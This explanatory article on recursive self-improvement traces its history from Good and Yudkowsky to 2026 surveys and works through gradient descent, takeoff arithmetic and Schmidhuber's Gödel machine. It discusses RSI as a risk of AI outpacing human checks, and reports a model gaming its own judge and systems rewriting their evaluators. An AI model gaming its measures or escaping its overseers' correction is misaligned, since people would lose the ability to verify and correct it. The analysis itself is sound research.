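# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it is, and how self-modification by proof differs from self-modification by gradient descent

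## Background: programs, proofs, weights and gradients

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself, including whatever produces its later improvements. A chess program that gets stronger by playing more games has improved, but it still learns by the same method. Under RSI, the method improves too, so the system is better at improving itself in the next round.

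Computers have long been able to change their own programs, but it is hard to show that a change is an improvement. Researchers have two very different ways of doing this, one from mathematical logic and one from machine learning.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965; some citations give 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough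 to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often omit that condition. For example, Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a list of dated quotations, ends the quotation just before it.

Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the paper as a warning against building it. He had sketched the same idea a few years before in Good (1962). There he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

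The definition alone doesn't establish that a machine that "could design better machines" would set off an "explosion". Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Ability keeps improving, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham quotes. It is the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be true, but it depends on how hard the design problems get, so we can't settle it by defining intelligence.

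Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed starting below human level. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) called for a "seed AI", a system initially less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then to use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used the term "recursive self-enhancement". The now standard phrase appears in his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which defines a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham credits the phrase to the printed version of 2007, but it was already in the abstract included in Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, posted on 21 April 2002. That use is five years older than the usual citation, though it may not be the first. Slides by the German computer scientist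 Jürgen Schmidhuber (2017) describe his 1987 diploma thesis as the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. He made that claim thirty years later, so it concerns the age of the design and doesn't show that the phrase was in use in 1987.

*Levels of Organization* also divides any improving process into an improver and the stock of material it works on. Yudkowsky calls the process weakly self-improving if only the stock grows, and strongly self-improving if gains in the stock also make the improver better. Human culture is weakly self-improving: knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but much the same kind of brain does the work in every century. Yudkowsky did not expect strong self-improvement to make AI easy to build. He thought human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages, because a system with little intelligence can improve only small parts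 of itself.

RSI counts as a catastrophic risk because an AI's capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. People need weeks or months to test an AI system, read its output and study its insides. If the system replaces itself several times in that period, their results will apply to a version no longer in use. A flaw they would otherwise have caught, such as a goal slightly different from the intended one, could then end up in a system too capable for them to correct. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that safeguards which rely on an AI's limited intelligence would fail in the long term for this reason. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), a philosophy article, pairs RSI with "computing overhang": if computing power keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, a huge amount of hardware will be ready to run that software when someone writes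 it. Either factor could make the change from human to machine control sudden. The argument depends on speed, because people would have plenty of time to inspect a system that took ten years over each improvement.

### Programs that edit programs

A computer stores programs as numbers in the same memory as other data, so one program can edit another just as it can edit a photograph or a spreadsheet. If a program's file contains the instruction "rate = 5", a second program can open the file, change the 5 to a 6, save it and run the new version. A program can also edit its own file this way.

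Every day, programmers rely on programs that rewrite programs. A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into instructions the machine can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. An optimising compiler can produce a faster version of itself by compiling its own source code. But the faster version applies the same optimisations, so repeating the process gains nothing. Yudkowsky puts optimising compilers on the lowest rung of his scale because they have a limited set of rigid routines, and the process ends once those routines have found every opportunity they can.

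Editing a program is easy, but most random edits to a working program do nothing useful or break it, so a self-modifying system needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. Schmidhuber describes the general approach as self-modifying code inside a framework which ensures that only "useful" modifications "are executed or survive". A system can reject bad changes before running them, as Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine does by requiring a proof, or it can run a change, look at the results and keep the change if it did well.

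### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, so a computer can apply them.

Here is a very small one, for addition. Write S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. There are two axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

The rules let us substitute a number for a letter and replace a term with its equal. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. This equals S(S0 + 0) by the second axiom. S0 + 0 equals S0 by the first axiom, so the whole expression equals SS0, which is 2. A proof is a list of lines, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Since a program is a string of numbers, a richer system of this kind can also express claims about programs,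 for example that a certain program stops within a thousand steps, or that one program scores higher than another.

Checking a proof takes little work because the checker only has to go down the list and confirm that each line follows. Finding a proof can be far harder. Suppose a searcher has ten possible moves at every step and the shortest proof has twenty steps. There are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of that length, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. A checker given the right sequence would have to look at only twenty lines. Good search programs do much better than blind trial because they skip unpromising branches, but no search method removes the problem altogether. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every statement and every set of axioms, whether the statement follows. If a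 searcher has found nothing after an hour, it may be a minute away from a proof, or there may be no proof to find.

A proof can follow every rule of a formal system and still reach a false conclusion. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose a designer gives a system the axiom that shorter programs always run faster, along with the lengths of two routines, 12 lines and 40 lines. The system proves that the 12-line routine is faster. This causes no contradiction, because none of its other axioms concern running times, but the conclusion is false if the 12-line routine contains a loop that runs for a year. Every line of the proof would still pass the check,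 and a machine that relied on it to replace the 40-line routine with the 12-line one would make itself far worse.

Inconsistency is even worse. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system would prove both that every change is useful and that every change is useless. A machine that rewrites itself based on proofs therefore needs at least a consistent system, though its designer wants a sound one.

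### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and passes on a value. The multipliers, and some numbers that the units add, are the network's weights, and they determine its behaviour. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but a large network has billions of weights, too many to write by hand, so training sets them.

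Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, turns an input x into the prediction a·x + b. Both weights start at 1. For the input 2, the right answer is 7, but the network predicts 1·2 + 1 = 3, which is 4 too low. A common loss is the squared error, which here is 4² = 16.

Which way should the weights move? Try a small change to each in turn:

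| Change | New prediction | New loss | Fall in loss per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 0.01 | 3.02 | 15.84 | about 16 |
| Raise b by 0.01 | 3.01 | 15.92 | about 8 |

Raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising a lowers it twice as much as raising b. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight. Its exact value here is (−16, −8), where the minus signs mean that the loss falls as the weights rise. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which here means moving a twice as far as b. With a step size of 0.05, a goes up by 0.05·16 = 0.8 and b by 0.05·8 = 0.4. The new prediction is 1.8·2 + 1.4 = 5, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 4. The program then calculates the slopes at the new weights and takes another step.

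The step size matters because a slope describes the loss only near the current weights. With a step size of 0.2, the toy network overshoots the right answer and predicts 11, which puts the loss back at 16. Real training works the same way, but with billions of slopes instead of two, averaged over many examples. Software calculates all the slopes together instead of testing each weight separately.

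In this procedure, a fixed program written by people computes the slopes and changes the weights, without the network reasoning about itself. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber treated the hard-wired weight-change algorithms of traditional networks as the limitation to overcome, and asked whether a network could run and improve its own weight-change algorithm instead.

### Counting the cost

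Self-modification by proof and self-modification by gradient descent both take computing time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses the limits on computation that restrict recursive self-improvement.

Computer scientists use O() notation, read "order of", to describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger. A method takes O(n²) steps on a problem of size n if, for all large enough n, the number of steps is at most some fixed number times n². Doubling the size of the problem then roughly quadruples that upper limit. The notation is useful because it leaves out the fixed number, called the constant factor, and so doesn't depend on the details of particular machines.

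The constants that this notation omits can be enormous. Suppose one method takes 1,000,000·n steps and another takes n². The first is O(n) and the second is O(n²), but the second is faster whenever n is less than a million. A method that takes 10<sup>30</sup> steps to prepare and then n steps to solve the problem is also O(n), the best possible order for any method that has to read its whole input. A supercomputer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 32,000 years to finish the preparation. A self-improving system can therefore be provably optimal in the O() sense and still take too long to run in practice.

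The FLOP, a cruder unit, is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition, multiplication or similar piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The toy network uses two FLOP per prediction, one to multiply a by x and one to add b. People measure training compute by adding up all such operations, including constant factors. This gives a total number of FLOP, whereas hardware makers quote speed in FLOP per second. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day.

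In self-modification by proof, a system changes itself after finding a proof that the change helps. Gradient descent adjusts a system's weights in the direction calculated to reduce its error.

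## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Neither a proof nor a gradient makes a process recursive. A network can take a million gradient steps and still learn by the rule its engineers wrote. A machine could prove that an edit will save it a second, make the edit, and never touch the part that looks for edits. For a process to count as RSI, three things have to be true:

1. The system itself causes the change.
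2. The change raises a stated measure of performance.
3. The changed part includes whatever produces later changes.

### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Many programs rewrite themselves without improving. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification, the lowest of his three levels. His examples are programs that scramble their own code to prevent reverse-engineering and computer viruses that do the same to evade detection software. Each rewrite changes how the code looks but leaves the algorithm the same. A virus that becomes harder to detect has still improved by one measure, though not if the measure is solving problems, which is why the second condition requires a *stated* measure.

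A stated measure of improvement can still be a poor one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned from the verdicts of its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Choosing a measure is harder for a general-purpose system, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

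The first condition rules out ordinary training, in which the engineers' program, not the network, makes the improvements. If we treat the network and its training program as a single system, that system does cause its own changes and so meets the first condition. It still fails the third, because training doesn't change the training program.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. It can't be the source code, since a system that keeps rewriting itself may end up with almost none of the original. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of such a system as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, with no further philosophical implication. The system can then be much larger than one program,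 and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the idea to a whole research operation made up of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. All of these readings are workable, but anyone who claims to have seen RSI needs to say which system they mean.

Without the third condition, a process is ordinary self-improvement, which is Yampolskiy's middle level. His standard example is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The candidates improve, but the rules for copying and changing them stay the same. Gains tend to come quickly at first and then taper off once the process has found the easy ones.

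A process can build on its own results for many rounds and still fail the third condition. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI model, the "author", writes a package of skills for an agent with a body, such as a robot, then revises the package after reading how it performed. The author's weights, prompts and tools stay fixed throughout, so the recursion is "over the artifact, not over the author". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns the condition into a usable question: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement? A chatbot that corrects one answer and then forgets the correction fails because it hasn't kept the change.

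### A better product or a better improver

For this definition, the third condition must mean that the system's improvement procedure itself gets better or, in Yampolskiy's phrase, that the system "gets better at getting better". Under a looser reading, a system could meet the condition just by being allowed to edit that procedure, even if its edits made the procedure worse.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion for measuring this. A system achieves "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build can match the last improvement with less effort, or beat it without any extra resources or information. An AI that improves faster because it bought twice as much memory doesn't meet this criterion, since the gain disappears when resources are held equal. Yampolskiy also says that buying more memory doesn't count, although inventing a faster kind of memory would.

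Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the matching experiment, a *swap test*. The test gives the improvers from the start and end of a run the same unimproved agent and the same budget, say a hundred hours of computing, and compares the agents they produce. Showing that the final agent beats the first one is not enough, because an unchanged improver can also produce a much better agent given enough time. Comparing a run in which the improver may change with a run in which it may not is also not enough, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on, which could explain a difference in results.

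Few researchers report doing the swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as RSI. Of those 90, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Some researchers may have run tests they left out of their papers. Even a proper test can be inconclusive. One of the studies reported this outcome when it compared an improver discovered by an AI with one engineered by people, where one scored 0.782 and the other 0.780. The shortage of tests doesn't show that the improvers failed to improve, but it does mean that most papers that use the term "recursive self-improvement" give little evidence that the improvement is recursive.

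Another question is whether the procedure that improves a system's learning must itself change. In meta-learning, a training procedure finds starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks in a few steps. These weights affect all later learning, so on a generous reading the system has improved how it improves. But people wrote the procedure that found the weights, and it does not change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore also requires that the mechanism that revises how the system learns be revised itself, and that the revised mechanism guide later cycles, which rules out standard meta-learning.

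### The rival definitions

Outside the technical literature, people use the phrase for both weaker and stronger kinds of improvement. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, sorted these uses into three groups. They wrote that everyone agrees RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models get improved. People disagree about how much feedback it takes.

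Some people count any feedback as recursive self-improvement. The note places Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in this group, along with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong. Others, such as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

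The laboratories also differ on what counts as RSI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report of September 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the report that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes the autonomous version, in which an AI designs the next system, which designs the next. Musk had said in March that each Grok model "is built by the one before it", but conceded that the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely, which implies that RSI comes in degrees.

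Each of these definitions has a drawback. If any feedback counts, RSI began some time ago, and the term can't single out anything that hasn't happened yet. The acceleration definition captures what most people worry about, but nobody can apply it by looking at how a system works. They would have to measure growth over several rounds, and the same loop could qualify one year and fail the next because the remaining problems had become harder.

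Defining recursive self-improvement by the absence of humans gives odd results, though it looks easier to apply. It would exclude a loop in which AI did everything except a monthly human sign-off, but include a fully automatic loop whose improver never changes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly points out that a research operation can run almost without people and still contribute little to the next system, because its outputs fail evaluation or never get used. Another operation can involve many people and still feed AI-generated research into the next system efficiently.

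The three conditions are stricter than "any feedback" because they require the improver to get better. They don't specify how fast the process goes or how many people take part, and these are better stated separately. The two METR researchers went further and dropped RSI as a technical term in their own work, asking instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Five cases

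The definitions give different results when we apply them to particular systems. In the table below, the first three columns of answers are for the three conditions, and the last three are for the rival definitions.

| Case | Causes its own change? | Raises a stated measure? | Improves what makes later changes? | Any feedback? | Self-sustaining acceleration? | No humans in the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
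| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | Yes: speed | Barely: faster, but with the same optimisations | Yes | No | Yes, once started |
| A game program learning by self-play | Yes, if the system includes its learning rule | Yes: games won | No: the learning rule stays fixed | Yes | No | Yes, once started |
| A network trained by engineers | No | Yes: lower loss | No | No | No | No |
| A learned optimiser that trains itself | Yes | Yes, if the loss falls | Yes, if its updates get better | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes, once started |
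| An AI that writes code for its successor | In part | Yes, if the successor scores higher | Yes, if the successor is also better at this work | Yes | Disputed | No, while people direct the work |

The compiler meets the third condition only briefly. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass over its own source code makes it perhaps 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes it gains nothing.

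Self-play is the most disputed case. The program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and it can learn more from the next round of games. This feedback involves no human. *From AGI to ASI* lists "data-driven" improvement among the mechanisms of RSI, so self-play would presumably qualify. The answer depends on whether "whatever produces later changes" includes better training data. One reason to include it is that progress would soon stall against a weak opponent. But then every learner that gathers its own data would be recursive, and the third condition would exclude hardly anything. It seems better to count the learning rule but not the games, which would make self-play a form of self-improvement that isn't recursive.

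A learned optimiser is a network that computes weight updates in place of a hand-written rule. If it updates its own weights and this makes its later updates better, it satisfies all three conditions, though the improvement could still stop after two rounds.

Whether an AI that writes code for its successor counts as RSI depends on what the code does. Code for a billing page doesn't change how the laboratory builds models, but code that makes training more efficient does. If the resulting model then finds still better training methods, the laboratory as a whole meets all three conditions. Yampolskiy calls improvement by mixed teams of people and machines *indirect* RSI, as opposed to *direct* RSI, in which the system makes every modification itself. He doubted that the human-led version that existed in 2015 should be called "self-improvement", because the scientists themselves were not enhanced.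 *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, also does not call its work RSI, because RSI requires a sustained loop in which each upgraded system further improves the process that produces its successors.

### Recursion without explosion

An agent that can improve its ability to improve itself won't necessarily get exponentially more from each step than from the one before, even if it passes the swap test every time. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, claims that it will.

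Suppose we measure the ability of two systems in points. In both, each new improver is 10% better than the last, meaning it would gain 10% more points from the same starting point with the same budget. Each system gains 5 points in the first round.

In the first system, the problems stay equally hard. The gains are 5, then 5.5, then 6.05 points, and they keep growing. The total grows without limit, reaching about 80 points after ten rounds and more than 5,800 after fifty.

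In the second system, each round's problems are 2.2 times as hard as those of the round before. The second gain is 5.5 ÷ 2.2 = 2.5 points, and the third is 6.05 ÷ 4.84 = 1.25. Each gain is half the last, so the total gain approaches 10 points but never reaches it. After ten rounds it is 9.99. This system meets all three conditions for recursive self-improvement, even though its total gain will always be small.

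What matters is the ratio *r* between the growth of the improver and the growth of the difficulty. It is 1.1 in the first system and 1.1 ÷ 2.2 = 0.5 in the second. If the first gain is *g* and *r* stays constant, the total after *n* rounds is

*g*(1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*).

For *r* below 1, the total gain never exceeds *g* / (1 − *r*), which here is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10. For *r* above 1, it grows without limit. At exactly 1 the formula does not apply, and the system gains 5 points every round.

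Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff, quoted in the Alignment Forum entry, is similar. He thought that RSI "should either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He is correct if *r* is constant, since only a value of exactly 1 gives steady progress. But *r* could start above 1 and fall as the easy discoveries run out, which would look like an explosion for some rounds and then fade. The economist Robin Hanson instead expected improvements to accumulate slowly, without a sharp change. The two METR researchers listed several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

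Even a reliable value of *r* would leave out how long each round takes. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while improvements take more and more work, for instance because more contributors work in parallel.

### Scales for partial cases

Most real systems only partly meet the conditions, and two schemes from 2026 grade them by degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026, first by what the system improves. In 393 papers the system improves its behaviour in use, in 340 its weights through a training phase, in 318 the evaluator that decides what counts as better, and in 139 the process of AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

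They also grade systems by loop closure, meaning who or what checks the improvements. In the least closed loops, a person reviews every change. In the middle group, an automatic signal, such as software tests, evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group.

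Chen, Wang and Qu reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed standard outside the loop. This is stricter than the three conditions. A system that rewrote its own learning rule but was always judged by the same external test would meet all three, but Chen, Wang and Qu would still class it as bounded. The second condition is also harder to verify once a system can rewrite its own evaluator, because a rising score may mean only that the test has become easier. Such a system might really be improving, but to show this, people would need an outside measure that the system couldn't change.

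The counts cover only published work, so they leave out anything AI companies do internally and don't publish. The sample favours recent papers, the sorting relied largely on keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections.

The other scheme comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere posted on 10 September 2026 without peer review. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five levels. At the lowest, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment. At the highest, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. *The Last AI Built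 by Humans* also requires improvements to outlast a single task and pass to successor systems.

Only the highest level clearly meets the third condition. The lower levels mostly measure how much of the work people have handed over, so a system could reach most of them with a fixed improver. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans because the handover is gradual.

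In the same article, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, raises the more basic objection that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This is too demanding as a definition, since a system can improve part of what produces its later changes without changing its hardware, but it may well be right as a prediction about growth. If the improver gets better while the hardware and testing stay the same, those fixed parts increasingly limit each round's gain, and the process may come to resemble the system that never passes 10 points.

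### A formal version

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) mathematically defines one class of RSI systems. The definition starts with a finite set of programs, each of which can write other programs in the set. Every program has a score, and lower is better. One program begins as the current program and writes a new one. If the new program has a lower score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise, the old one tries again.

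So far, this describes any search that keeps the best thing it has found. The choice of score makes it recursive. Wang takes the best program in the set as the target and scores every other program by the average number of steps the process needs to get from that program to the target. A low score therefore means that a program is good at leading to better programs, whatever else it can do.

Wang's own example has four programs. The target, *p*<sub>1</sub>, scores 0. The others write new programs with these probabilities:

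| Current program | Writes *p*<sub>1</sub> | Writes *p*<sub>2</sub> | Writes *p*<sub>3</sub> | Writes *p*<sub>4</sub> | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>2</sub> | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.33 |
| *p*<sub>3</sub> | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| *p*<sub>4</sub> | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% | 3.06 |

*p*<sub>2</sub> writes the target three times in four, and the process rejects its other attempts, so it needs 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 steps on average. For *p*<sub>3</sub>, half the attempts change nothing, a quarter reach the target and a quarter lead to *p*<sub>2</sub>. Its score *E* therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.5*E*, which gives *E* = 2.67. The last program cannot write the target directly, but it writes *p*<sub>2</sub> with probability 0.58. It takes 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72 steps on average to reach *p*<sub>2</sub>, and another 1.33 to reach the target. Its score of 3.06 is not much worse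 than that of *p*<sub>3</sub>, although it would fail a test based only on whether a program can write the target directly.

The scoring is circular, because the number of steps depends on which replacements the process accepts, and that depends on the scores. Wang resolves this by working outwards from the target, scoring the program with the shortest expected route first, then the next shortest, much as route-planning software works out distances on a map. Wang proves that scores computed this way agree with the process they define.

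Wang then simulated sets of up to 2<sup>20</sup> programs, a little over a million, with randomly generated probabilities. The starting program chose uniformly from the whole set, so by itself it would have needed about a million attempts to hit the target in the largest set. When the scores decided which programs took over, the expected number of steps rose only with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added roughly the same number of steps. In 100 runs on one set of the largest size, the process reached the target every time.

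The result depends on strong assumptions. The set of programs is finite, so improvement must end at the target. What a program writes depends only on that program, not on anything the process has learned. The programs are lists of probabilities, so the simulation can't show that real software would behave the same way. Most importantly, the process has every score before it begins, and Wang acknowledges that computing the scores takes longer than trying every program in the set. The process is fast because it has exact scores in advance. A system without them has to judge candidate programs another way. Wang suggests giving a candidate program-design tasks whose results can be scored, or reasoning about how it will behave, including the rewrites it will go on to make. Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink had already treated that reasoning as a search for proofs.

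## Self-modification by proof: the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the code that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

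### The solver and the searcher

The machine starts with two programs. The solver deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot. It can be any existing method, and it will usually be far from the best one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the machine's code, along with proofs that they help. The two programs run side by side on one computer, so a third part has to divide the time between them. Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, called this part the scheduler in an interview about building such a machine, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). The searcher can rewrite the scheduler as well. One of the simplest rewrites changes only how much time each program gets.

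The machine runs for *T* steps, and at each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation. The state, *s*, is a string of bits containing everything in the machine's memory at a given step, including its programs. The environment, *Env*, reacts to the machine's outputs and sends it inputs. Some inputs carry rewards, which are numbers measuring how well the machine is doing.

A utility function defines the machine's goal. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected sum of all rewards from the current step *t* to the end of the machine's life:

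*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*. E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by the probabilities μ, and the vertical bar means "given the present state of the machine and its environment". If a plan has a 60% chance of earning 100 and a 40% chance of earning 50, its utility is 60 + 20 = 80. The designer has to specify a set of probability distributions that includes μ, but nobody has to know μ exactly.

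Slow computation lowers this sum if the machine could have been earning rewards in that time. Being destroyed also lowers it, since a robot that drives off a cliff loses every later reward. The designer can choose another goal, such as the highest worst-case total or the most reward per hour, as long as a formula can express it.

### The axioms

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms that describe itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber's example machine has six groups of them:

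| Axioms | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the state | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Reward | Rewards, and the costs of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How inputs can depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
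| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and operations on strings of bits | The usual rules for expected values |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the programs | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for *u* |

The environment axioms can assume very little, for instance only that some computer program could calculate the probabilities of the inputs, or they can assume that the environment is completely predictable. Stronger assumptions let the machine prove more but are more likely to be false.

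The initial-state axioms look circular, because they sit in the machine's memory and have to describe everything in that memory, including themselves. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself with something else added. But a text can contain instructions for producing itself:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

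Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole line, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. Schmidhuber uses the same trick. Software can include a program that prints the software, so the machine can hold a complete description of itself.

### How the machine writes a proof

The searcher generates and runs small programs called proof techniques, which write the proofs. A short proof technique can write a very long proof, just as a three-line loop can print a million lines. The searcher tries them systematically and gives more time to the shorter ones. A proof technique can do ordinary arithmetic and read the machine's memory, but it can only build a proof or trigger a rewrite through six special instructions:

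1. *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
2. *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those lines, the proof technique stops.
3. *delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory, after which later steps can no longer use that line.
4. *set-switchprog* stores a candidate rewrite, which is itself a program, under the name *switchprog*.
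5. *check* tests whether the last line of the proof shows that running *switchprog* would be useful, and starts the switch if it does.
6. *state2theorem* reads part of the machine's current memory and adds what it finds as a theorem.

Every line therefore comes from an axiom, a valid rule or an observation. A proof technique cannot insert a line that doesn't follow, so the machine doesn't have to check the finished proof separately.

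The last instruction, *state2theorem*, is unusual because it adds a theorem by observing the machine's current state, which ordinary logic doesn't allow. The machine needs it because it can't always derive its inputs from its initial axioms, and because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. But some parts of memory change while the machine reads them, such as the pointer to the next instruction, which moves many times before any routine could finish reading it. *state2theorem* therefore first checks whether it can read the requested bits without changing them, and adds nothing if it can't. It also labels each observation with a time. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555, because checking the bits and reading the clock take 5,555 steps.

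### The target theorem and the switch

Before it can rewrite itself, the machine has to prove a statement of this form, called a target theorem:

*u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 1), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)] > *u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 0), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)]

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". Both sides describe the same machine in the same environment at step *t*<sub>1</sub>, except for one bit. The machine runs *switchprog* if the bit is 1 and keeps its present software if the bit is 0. The target theorem is that running *switchprog* has higher utility.

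If the machine keeps its present software for now, it also keeps searching for proofs. The right-hand side is therefore the value of a future in which the machine can still adopt any change it later proves useful. This is usually higher than the value of keeping the present program forever.

For example, suppose the present program would earn 80 over the rest of its life if it never changed. The searcher has a candidate that would earn 100 but deletes the searcher to save time. If the machine waits, the searcher will find a better rewrite next week, bringing the total to 120. The target theorem for the candidate is false because 100 is less than 120, even though the candidate beats the present program. Suppose a second candidate makes the same improvement but keeps the searcher, so the machine can still adopt next week's rewrite and earn 130 in total. Its target theorem is true because 130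 is more than 120. The left-hand side also includes later rewrites, provided the candidate leaves the machine able to make them.

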